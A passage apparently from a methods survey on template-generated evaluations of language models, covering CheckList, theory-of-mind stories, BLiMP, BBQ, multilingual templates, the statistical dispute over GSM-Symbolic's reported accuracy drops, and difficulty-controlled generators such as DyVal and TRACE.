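| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Instances per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list. The template tools raised the number of instances per test about fortyfold but the number of faults found only from 5.5 to 6.2, and with six people per group that difference could easily be chance. Such a small increase isn't surprising if the model failed some tests almost completely, since a handful of instances is enough to reveal such a failure. But Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without the tools often missed faults because their examples were too similar. Participants themselves rated how serious the faults were, but a new rater's scores gave nearly the same totals.

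CheckList also helped people who already tested their model thoroughly. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment model thought of about 30 tests and ran about 20. They found many new faults, even though they had their own benchmarks for some of the abilities they tested, including negation.

### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Psychologists test it in children with stories in which somebody misses an event. Suppose Sally and Anne are in a room with some celery in a basket, and Sally moves the celery to a box. If Anne left before the move, she will look in the basket. If she stayed, she will look in the box. The celery is really in the box either way, so a model that gets its true location wrong has failed to follow the story, and its answer about Anne is no evidence about beliefs. (*TimeToM*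 (2024), a paper on improving such reasoning, gives this story with questions of both kinds.)

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) generated stories of this sort in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*. All the models they tested failed, and accuracy fell further when they inserted random sentences at test time. A model that relies on where sentences usually appear in a story would show the same drop.

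Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, found that biases in existing tests let models solve them without any theory of mind. The stories followed a formula that a model could learn in training. The generator for their replacement test, ToMi, varies the order of sentences, adds irrelevant ones and records each character's beliefs as it produces the story. Le and colleagues use this record to sort the stories into those with true beliefs, false beliefs and second-order false beliefs, which are mistakes about what somebody else believes. They then discard surplus stories so that the three types are equally common. Models that had succeeded on the older tests failed on ToMi.

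According to *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), ToMi's stories can leave a container's location unclear, so a model may give a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Some second-order questions also had the wrong answer marked as correct. The paper corrected those answers and added a sentence stating where each container is.

*ToMChallenges* (2023) points out that irrelevant sentences matter more for models trained on such stories than for models that answer without that training. This fits the small effect that smoothing the answers had on GPT-4o in ReasonVQA. But tests of general-purpose models still need a control for poor reading. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) pairs each question about a belief with an equivalent one that a model can answer by searching the story for the right event. A model that answers only the event question correctly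 has followed the story but not the character's point of view.

### BLiMP's pairs of sentences

Early language models were poor at answering questions, but they could assign a probability to any sentence. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses these probabilities to test a model's grammar on pairs of sentences, one acceptable ("The cats annoy Tim") and one not ("The cats annoys Tim"). A model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. Long sentences and rare words also lower the probability, so the templates keep length and vocabulary nearly the same within a pair.

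BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns, grouped into 12 areas of grammar. GPT-2, the best model tested, got 81.5% right, compared with 88.6% for individual people. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored 61.2%, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 scored 99.6% on pairs testing words like "themselves" and "herself", but only 70.6% on "island" rules, which restrict how English forms questions (people scored 84.9%). One island pair is "Which bikes is John fixing?" and the ungrammatical "Which is John fixing bikes?"

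A high score in one area of grammar doesn't prove that a model has learned the underlying rule. A clause after "what" has to be missing a part, as in "what many waiters find", while a clause after "that" has to be complete. The models mostly noticed the error when a clause after "what" was complete, but not when a clause after "that" was missing a part. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise looking at several patterns before concluding that a model knows a rule.

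Templates can also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers." Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) replies that oddness may interact with grammar. It cites research in which implausible content affected people's judgements even when they only had to choose between two sentences. The oddness cancels out only if it affects both sentences equally, and BLiMP doesn't test whether it does.

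Their more serious objection is that many patterns don't require grammar. For each pattern, they wrote a simple rule based on word order or the presence of certain words. The rules averaged 84.35%, slightly more than GPT-2, and solved 14 of the 67 patterns perfectly. In the patterns for subject-verb agreement, the subject is always the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" is enough. In Zorro, a similar test with a simpler vocabulary, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves one pattern completely.

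These rules don't show that GPT-2 used shortcuts. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote them to fit patterns they already knew, while GPT-2 was not trained on the pairs and so could not have learned from them to check for "the" in a particular place. The researchers claim only that it is hard to exclude the possibility that models follow such rules. For subject-verb agreement, BLiMP's own results are evidence that GPT-2 did not always use the first noun. It scored 22 points lower when another noun came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake," which would not have affected a model that followed that rule.

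Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend adding tests based on hand-written sentences, such as LI-Adger, whose sentences come from a linguistics journal and a textbook. It has 519 sentence types with eight plausible examples of each, and people rated every sentence on a scale. Evaluators can check whether a model scores the eight examples of a type consistently. Within a type, people's ratings varied by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55. The scores of a crude model that looks at three words at a time varied by only 0.33 under one way of scoring, so consistent scores don't prove that a model knows grammar. LI-Adger covers more structures than BLiMP but is smaller and doesn't label them by area of grammar, which makes it less useful for locating a weakness.

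### BBQ's questions about stereotypes

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is designed to test whether a model that picks the wrong person when answering a question is biased or just bad at reading. Its 325 handwritten templates, each based on a documented stereotype about age, religion, disability or another characteristic, produce 58,492 multiple-choice questions.

Each template has an ambiguous context, a clarification that a program can add, a negative question and a non-negative one. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after maths to talk to the teacher. The clarification adds that one of them found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing. The correct answers are:

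| What the model reads | "Who is bad at math?" | "Who is good at math?" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ambiguous context | Unknown | Unknown |
| The girl is afraid of failing | The girl | The boy |
| The boy is afraid of failing | The boy | The girl |

The stereotyped answers are "the girl" to the negative question and "the boy" to the other, whatever the context. Poor reading should lower accuracy about equally in both clarified versions, while bias should lower it more when the boy is the one who struggles. The two questions also help identify a model that prefers one label, because a model that always answers "the girl" gives the stereotyped answer to one question and the opposite answer to the other.

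Parrish and colleagues summarise this in a bias score. If $b$ answers fit the stereotype and $n$ answers name a person instead of choosing "unknown", the scores are

$$s_{\text{clarified}} = \frac{2b}{n} - 1 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1-a)\left(\frac{2b}{n} - 1\right)$$

where $a$ is the accuracy in ambiguous contexts, and $b$ and $n$ are counted separately for each kind of context. A score of 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean and −1 means that every answer goes against it.

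One template describes the rooms of two students, one of them obese. When asked whose room was sloppy, the question-answering model UnifiedQA chose the obese student 80.1% of the time. When asked whose room was neat, it chose the other student 88.9% of the time. All its other answers were "unknown", so every answer that named a student matched the stereotype, and the bracketed term in the bias score is 1. With equal numbers of both questions, accuracy is 15.5% and the bias score is about 0.85. This is an extreme case based on only 72 examples.

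The bias score for ambiguous questions equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. Suppose one model answers "unknown" 60% of the time, gives the stereotyped answer 30% of the time and the opposite answer 10%. Another never answers "unknown", and gives the stereotyped answer 60% of the time and the opposite answer 40%. Both score 0.2, although only the first ever gives the correct answer, "unknown". The bias score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

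In ambiguous contexts, no model scored above 67.5%, and between 56% and 77% of the errors matched the stereotype. UnifiedQA, the strongest model on ordinary tests, had the highest share of stereotyped errors. When the context included a clarification, accuracy was up to 3.4 points lower if the correct answer went against the stereotype. On questions about gender, the gap was over 5 points for most models. The models thus relied on stereotypes mainly when the text didn't give the answer.

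BBQ's categories are poorly balanced. Questions that combine race with gender or with income make up 46% of the set, while those about sexual orientation make up 1.5%, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024). Parrish and colleagues found the results for the combined categories too inconsistent to support a conclusion and analysed them separately.

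They also warn that a bias score near zero doesn't prove a model unbiased. Most categories have only 25 templates, and all the stereotypes come from the English-speaking United States. A model that picks answers at random would also score about zero. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of "vacuous neutrality" in small language models, reports bias scores alongside a separate measure of how well the model answers.

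*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses BBQ to compare ways of reducing bias and reports accuracy separately for ambiguous and clarified contexts. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% on the ambiguous contexts, so a high score there means little by itself, as with TDIUC's absurd questions. Two of the methods reduced bias in ambiguous contexts with little loss of accuracy in clarified ones.

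### Templates in other languages

Even in English, not every label fits every sentence, so Parrish and colleagues often had to write separate word lists for each template about age or disability. In languages with more inflection, a new name can require changes to the rest of the sentence. MLAMA, a test of factual knowledge in 53 languages, fills translated templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]" with names from a database. In Russian, the verb has to match the person's gender and the place name needs a case ending. MLAMA's template always uses the masculine verb, so its sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya is ungrammatical.

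Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, filled the English templates first and then translated the complete sentences with Google Translate. The share of facts that Llama-2-7b ranked first rose from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian and from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech, but hardly changed in Croatian (70.7% and 70.4%). Faults in the questions therefore caused part of what looked like missing knowledge in Russian and Czech. Grammar may not account for the whole gain, because translating whole sentences can also improve the choice of words.

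A test built on a contrast can fail if the language doesn't make that contrast. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines tests used for Icelandic. Its error counts don't include any template-based sets, but it describes similar problems in other tests made by rule or by a model. GAMBIT+ consists of pairs of translations that should differ only in the grammatical gender of a job title. An earlier study had found that 381 of 394 Icelandic job titles were masculine, and people generally use them for women too. The language model that wrote the pairs invented feminine forms, or repeated the same word with "(fem.)" after it. A difference in scores between such sentences may come from a made-up word rather than gender bias.

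ScaLA, another of these tests, deletes a word or swaps two neighbouring words in a sentence, which is meant to make it ungrammatical. Some of the altered Icelandic sentences are still grammatical, so a model that correctly accepts them loses points. ScaLA's designer had checked only a sample of the Danish sentences. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend involving native speakers and checking at least a sample of the sentences in each language.

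In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) translated 100 templates from GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems with changeable names and numbers, into five languages. They had native speakers check the templates, then filled them in to produce 50 versions of each. They also translated 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, but kept only 371. The prompts they dropped included instructions about capital letters, which Arabic and Hindi don't have.

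In each language, checking 100 templates takes far less work than checking 5,000 finished questions. But a template can be correct with one name and wrong with another, as happens with men's and women's names in MLAMA, so someone also has to check finished questions with different kinds of values in the slots.

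## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The maths templates that Ojewale and colleagues translated come from Apple's GSM-Symbolic test. To build it, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new instances than on the originals, and much lower when the problem also contained an irrelevant sentence. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) repeated the main experiment and found that most of the drops could be due to chance, and that the new instances had larger numbers than the originals.

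### From a word problem to a template

The problems in GSM-Symbolic come from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because GSM8K is public, a model may have seen its questions and answers in training, which researchers call contamination, and could then answer correctly from memory. Changing the numbers changes the answer, so remembering the old one no longer helps.

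In one original, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls. Here is a shortened version of the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues made from it:

{NAME} gets out toys for her {RELATIVE}: {X} blocks, {Y} stuffed animals and {Z} rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to {TOTAL}. How many balls were in the tube?

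The relative is a nephew, cousin or brother. X, Y and Z each lie between 5 and 100, the answer lies between 85 and 200, and the total must equal the sum of all four. One instance has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the answer is 90. Other templates add conditions, such as requiring one number to divide another so that the answer is whole. The researchers read ten instances of each template and rechecked every question that fewer than two models got right.

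The 5,000 instances form 50 sets of 100, with one instance of each template per set. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on them, starting each prompt with eight solved problems.

### What the models scored

GSM-Symbolic also includes easier and harder versions of its problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to work out the price of a 60-minute call, which is $31. One harder version lowers the rate again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The next also takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces the price to $18.

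Here are the results for six models, in per cent:

| Model | Originals | One clause fewer | New instances | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
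| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Changing only the names left the average close to the original score, while changing the numbers lowered the average and caused more variation.

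The irrelevant sentences lowered scores the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some models still did badly when given eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant sentence.

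Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drop on new instances. They hypothesize, based on all the results together, that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

Accuracy does drop on harder problems, but the drop alone doesn't support that conclusion, since people also do worse when a problem has more steps. Arithmetic slips can't explain it. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B-it wrote out for the problems with two extra clauses, and 97.1% were correct. At that rate, a problem would need about 30 calculations for slips alone to bring accuracy down to 42%.

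The published results also seem to contain a mix-up. Seven models appear both as a base model and as a version trained further to follow instructions, and in five of these pairs the two versions have the same accuracy and standard deviation on the new instances. When Długosz and colleagues reran the models, the two versions of Gemma2-9B scored 61.1% and 82.6%. The base version of Gemma-7B, which had the largest drop in the published results (24.4 points), dropped by only 0.3 points. Llama3-8B's gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6. Długosz and colleagues suggest that model versions or small details of the prompt caused the differences between the two sets of results, but for these base models it seems likelier that somebody entered the other version's results.

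### Is the variation surprising?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov were early critics of GSM-Symbolic's statistics. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, they point out that chance alone makes scores on 100 questions vary. Gemma2-9B's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The highest and lowest of 50 random draws are usually about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so one would expect a gap of about 13 points between the model's highest and lowest scores.

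The increase in variation on harder problems has a similar explanation. The standard error is largest at an accuracy of 50%, so a model's scores vary more as its accuracy falls from 80% towards 50%, whatever method it uses to solve the problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that somebody who really understands a problem should solve it every time, so there should be almost no variation to explain. This is a good argument when only the names change, because names have no effect on the arithmetic. If a model solves a problem about Sophie and fails the same problem about Valeria, it has a weakness, even if its average stays the same. The argument is less convincing when the numbers change, because a model can choose the right steps and still add incorrectly.

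### Why 5,000 instances are worth about 200 questions

A model that fails the bouncy-ball problem with one set of numbers will probably fail it with others, so its second answer adds less information than an answer to a new problem would. How much less depends on the correlation $r$ between a model's results on two instances of the same template. With $N$ instances in total and $k$ per template, the effective number of independent questions is

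$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. If $r$ is 0, all 5,000 instances count in full. If $r$ is 1, the test is worth only 100 questions, one per template. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and 5,000 / 25.5 is about 196. Here is the same calculation for other numbers of instances, still with 100 templates and a correlation of 0.5:

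| Instances per template | Total instances | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 200 |

For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 0.6 points if one treats the 5,000 instances as independent, and 2.9 points if one counts them as 196 effective questions. Only adding more templates could reduce the 2.9-point error much further.

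A correlation of 0.5 turns out to be realistic. Every set contains the same 100 templates, so scores differ between sets only because a model's results change within templates. The more correlated these results are, the less the scores vary. If $p$ is the model's accuracy and $SD$ is the standard deviation of its scores across the sets, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{SD^2}{p(1-p)/100}$$

In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, phi-2 scored 39.7% with a standard deviation of 3.39 points across the sets. With 100 independent questions, the standard deviation would have been 4.89 points. The correlation is therefore 1 − (3.39/4.89)², or 0.52. Calculated the same way, the correlation averages 0.49 across the 20 models in the rerun.

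Evaluators don't have to estimate $r$ first. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the dependence directly from the results. If $s_{ti}$ is 1 when the model solves instance $i$ of template $t$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_t\sum_{i\neq j}(s_{ti}-\bar{s})(s_{tj}-\bar{s})}$$

Each product is positive when the model gets both instances right or both wrong, so a model that is consistent within templates has a larger standard error. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for comparing models on clustered or paired results.

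The correction is necessary for claims about school maths problems in general. For these 100 templates alone, 5,000 instances give a standard error of about 0.4 points. Having many instances of each template also lets researchers compare templates more reliably than they could with one question per template. In a subset of ten, Ojewale and colleagues found that a template about probability was consistently the hardest across models and languages.

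### Comparing the instances with their originals

The dispute is mainly about the drop from the originals to the new instances. Each original has the same structure as its 50 instances, so an evaluator can subtract one accuracy from the other within each template. Hard templates then lower both sides, and most of their difficulty cancels out. If the originals and the instances are really equally hard, the standard error of the average difference is

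$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-r)}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

where $T$ is the number of templates. For a model that scores 80%, with $T=100$, $k=50$ and $r=0.5$, this is 2.86 points. If one ignored the pairing and compared 100 questions with 196 effective ones, it would be 4.9 points.

The pairing helps a lot, but more instances of each template would not. With unlimited instances, the standard error would still be 2.83 points, because each template has only one original problem, which the model gets either right or wrong. Making templates from 300 more GSM8K problems would halve the standard error.

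A drop therefore has to exceed about 5.6 points to be significant at the 5% level, and the test would detect a true drop of about 8 points four times out of five. Most of the drops Mirzadeh and colleagues reported are smaller than 8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score on the 100 originals as exact. This makes the standard error for Gemma2-9B only 3.0/√50, or 0.4 points, so almost any drop looks significant. They now describe the objections to this test and accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

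Ivanova and colleagues made the opposite compromise. They had no results for individual questions, so they compared each model's two scores without pairing the questions. They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did significantly worse on the new instances and one did significantly better. But two of these four are the base versions of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, whose results are probably wrong.

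### Eight of twenty models

Długosz and colleagues had the question-level results they needed, because they ran the models themselves. They tested 20 of the original 25, all of them open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each one, they fitted a mixed model, a formula that combines an effect common to all questions with a separate baseline for each template:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{new} + u_t$$

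Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, "new" is 1 for a new instance and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ is the template's random intercept, which accounts for some templates being easier than others. If $\beta_1$ is negative, the model does worse on new instances of a template than on the original. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with replacement and keeping all of each template's questions together.

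Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.25. Only phi-2's drop, of 20.3 points, remained significant.

A non-significant result doesn't mean that a model had no drop. The smallest significant drop was 6.9 points and the largest non-significant one was 7.1, so "not significant" mostly meant "less than seven points". Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. All eight significant changes were drops, whereas chance would produce gains as often as drops.

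The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would seem to get worse. Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. Ivanova and colleagues tried to allow for this by choosing one model from each of seven families. The drop was just significant when they used the largest model from each family (p = 0.047), but not when they used the smallest (p = 0.078). Most likely, many of these models did get somewhat worse, but the test had too few originals to measure the drop for each one.

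### Larger numbers

Even a drop in accuracy that is certainly real could have several causes. In the instance with 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, Mistral-7B-Instruct added the three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, got −80 and output that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is in the arithmetic, and the second is in the order of subtraction.

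New instances give models more opportunities to make the first kind of mistake. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template about toys can't produce its original question, because Sophie's total of 62 and her answer of 14 are both below the permitted ranges. To estimate the effect, they measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three calculations right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

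Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this, writing that they had to widen the number ranges slightly to get enough instances but that models still calculate accurately with such numbers. Of the calculations Gemma2-9B-it wrote out, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new instances. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions. The new instances had significantly larger ones. Their test treats numbers from the same template as independent, which overstates its certainty, but the example with the toys leaves little doubt that at least some ranges moved upwards. They then gave every question a score for number size,

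$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

where $n$ runs over the numbers in the question. Sophie's problem scores 5.1 and the instance with the total of 238 scores 7.4. When they added $\gamma$ to the mixed model, four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant.

The loss of significance does not show that number size explained those four drops, because a small change can push a p-value from just below the threshold to above it. Controlling for number size removed about half of the estimated effect, measured in log-odds, for Phi-3.5-mini, about two fifths for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and only about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. For gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, which stayed significant, the estimate became slightly larger.

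A designer who wants to test for contamination should therefore keep the new numbers as close in size to the old ones as possible. (Someone looking for weaknesses can instead search for slot values that make a model fail.) Even then, the test can miss some effects of contamination, because a model that has memorised how to solve the bouncy-ball problem can apply the same steps to any instance and get credit for reasoning.

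### Rewritten prompts and Python answers

To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues tested four new prompts on the eight models with significant drops. One reworded the eight solved examples. Another divided each solution under headings for the known quantities, the quantity to find and the calculation. The other two asked for a short Python program, one with a similar layout and one without. Running the program gave the answer, so a model had to choose the right steps but didn't have to do the arithmetic.

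The table gives the accuracy on the originals and then on the new instances, in per cent:

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | With headings | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 → 79.4 | 73 → 72.8 | 77 → 76.2 | 81 → 76.6 |
| gemma-2b | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69 → 61.1 | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 |
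| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75.1 | 73 → 68.7 | 78 → 77.7 | 75 → 78.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31 → 22.8 | 24 → 24.6 | 29 → 28.3 | 47 → 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36 → 27.5 | 26 → 25.7 | 35 → 29.2 | 41 → 43.4 |

Phi-2 is the clearest case. Writing Python raised its accuracy by 27 points on the new instances and by only 3 on the originals. It evidently chose the right steps but often got the calculations wrong. Larger numbers also no longer lowered its accuracy once a program did the arithmetic.

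For other models, the drop disappeared because the changed prompts hurt their performance. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the examples for Phi-3.5-mini, its accuracy fell by 7 points on the new instances and by 14 on the originals, which closed the gap. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer with the reworded examples or the headings. The researchers suggest that it couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time.

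They think gemma-2b has trouble remembering which number belongs to which object, because its drop in accuracy remained with reworded examples but disappeared when headings helped it list the quantities. The evidence for this is thin, because with headings the model solved only 12 of the originals, compared with 21 with reworded examples, while its accuracy on the new instances rose by less than 4 points.

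The scores of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral dropped only with the original prompt, and the drops had little to do with number size. Długosz and colleagues attribute them to patterns learned in training, mainly because they found no other explanation. But with headings, gemma-2-9b gained 10 points on the new instances and only 3 on the originals. A model that could solve only problems it had memorised would not have gained so much on new ones.

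The researchers picked the eight models with the largest drops on the first prompt, and some of those drops were probably partly due to luck. One would therefore expect them to shrink with any new prompt, even one that didn't address the cause. Phi-2 is again the exception, since its drop was too large to be luck and remained at 17 points with headings.

### When the irrelevant sentence is relevant

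None of these objections applies to the irrelevant sentences. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse with them, and Długosz and colleagues did not test them. Their study also included no model with more than 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and no model newer than those in the original study. In 2024, the scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview fell by only 0.1 and 3.3 points on ordinary new instances, but by 32 and 19 points with an irrelevant sentence added.

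*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested that result on newer models. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant sentences, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones based on the three published examples. The rerun used 1,000 ordinary instances, ten per template, which reduces precision only slightly (182 effective questions instead of 196). Removing faulty sentences left 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed large drops on these questions, similar to those in the original study.

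However, many of the added sentences were not clearly irrelevant. In one, a review reclassified three of a player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which plausibly changes his points total. The template's program ignores the added sentence and still treats the old answer as correct, so a model that adjusts its calculation is marked wrong.

GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 sentences to be truly irrelevant. One of the 117 offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more to somebody buying fewer. On these 117 questions, the three models' scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o was probably the same version that Apple had tested, so newer training can't explain the change in its result, which must come from the choice of sentences.

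There are two reasons for caution. With 117 questions, a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed, though a drop of 30 points could not. More seriously, the judge was a language model. If language models tend to mistake certain irrelevant sentences for relevant ones, GPT-5.5 may have labelled those sentences ambiguous and removed the questions on which the other models would have failed. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the sentences, keeping about 36% and often disagreeing with GPT-5.5. The drops were indistinguishable from zero on its selection too, but people would have to check the sentences to settle the matter. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every error in the original study, since few readers would subtract Oliver's five small kiwis.

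The evidence on 2026's frontier models is therefore limited to two Claude models and one set of English problems, on which clearly irrelevant sentences made hardly any difference. Mila's Kosei Uemura and colleagues tested models in nine languages with MGSM-Pro, a benchmark they built with five instances of each problem that vary the names, numbers and irrelevant context. Changing the numbers still caused large drops in accuracy in many of the languages that have little training text.

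## 2023 to 2026: difficulty settings and the search for failures

Mirzadeh and colleagues made school maths problems harder by adding a clause or two. Other generators have a numerical setting for difficulty, such as the number of steps, which an evaluator can raise until a model fails. Raising the setting usually changes several other things about the question too, so the falling score may not measure only how far the model can reason. More recently, researchers have written programs that search for the questions a model fails most often.

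### Depth, length and number of steps

DyVal (2023), by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, has an early example of such a setting. It builds each question from a graph in which some nodes hold fixed values and every other node combines the values of the nodes that feed into it. An arithmetic question with two calculations might read: "a is 3. b is 5. c is a plus b. d is 2. e is c times d. What is e?"

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) lists six settings for DyVal: the task (arithmetic, linear equations or one of three kinds of logic), the depth of the graph (2 to 10), the number of nodes that feed into each node (2 to 4), the number of extra links, the number of random descriptions added, and the order of the sentences. These settings give 4,440 combinations, excluding graphs that would be too large.

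If each node in the graph takes input from two others, every extra level roughly doubles the number of calculations, the length of the question and the number of values to track. A model that fails on deep graphs might be bad at long chains of reasoning, or it might just lose track of information in long texts.

Adding steps also lowers the score even if the model is equally accurate on every step, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets 99% of single calculations right will complete a hundred without an error only 37% of the time.

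To read a falling accuracy curve as a limit on reasoning, an evaluator has to keep other features of the questions, such as length, fixed or measure their effects separately. The evaluator can pad shallow questions to the length of deep ones, similar to what Vellamcheti and colleagues did with filler text, or measure accuracy on single steps and calculate how far single-step errors alone should lower the curve. Length can also distort measurements taken inside the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, measured how strongly a model's internal state reacts to small disturbances. The reaction weakened on harder graph problems, largely because those problems take more text to write out.

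### TRACE's six levels

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, controlled more of these features. Their generator, TRACE, writes puzzles about when events happen. For example, if A is before B, and B contains C, is A before C? (It is.) There are 13 possible relations between two events, including "before", "meets", "overlaps" and "equals". The generator calculates a difficulty score,

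$$D = n^{1.75}\,\bar{w}$$

where $n$ is the number of events and $\bar{w}$ is the average weight of the relations in the premises. The weights run from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps" and "during". Zhou and colleagues chose the exponent so that the smallest possible puzzle, with three events and two premises, scores about 10.

The benchmark has 200 questions at each of six levels. The last column here follows from the published difficulty scores:

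| Target difficulty | Events | Pairs of events | Premises | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 45 | 7 | 21 | 10 | 1.49 |
| 80 | 10 | 45 | 22 | 1.44 |
| 115 | 12 | 66 | 33 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 14 | 91 | 46 | 1.46 |
| 185 | 16 | 120 | 60 | 1.45 |

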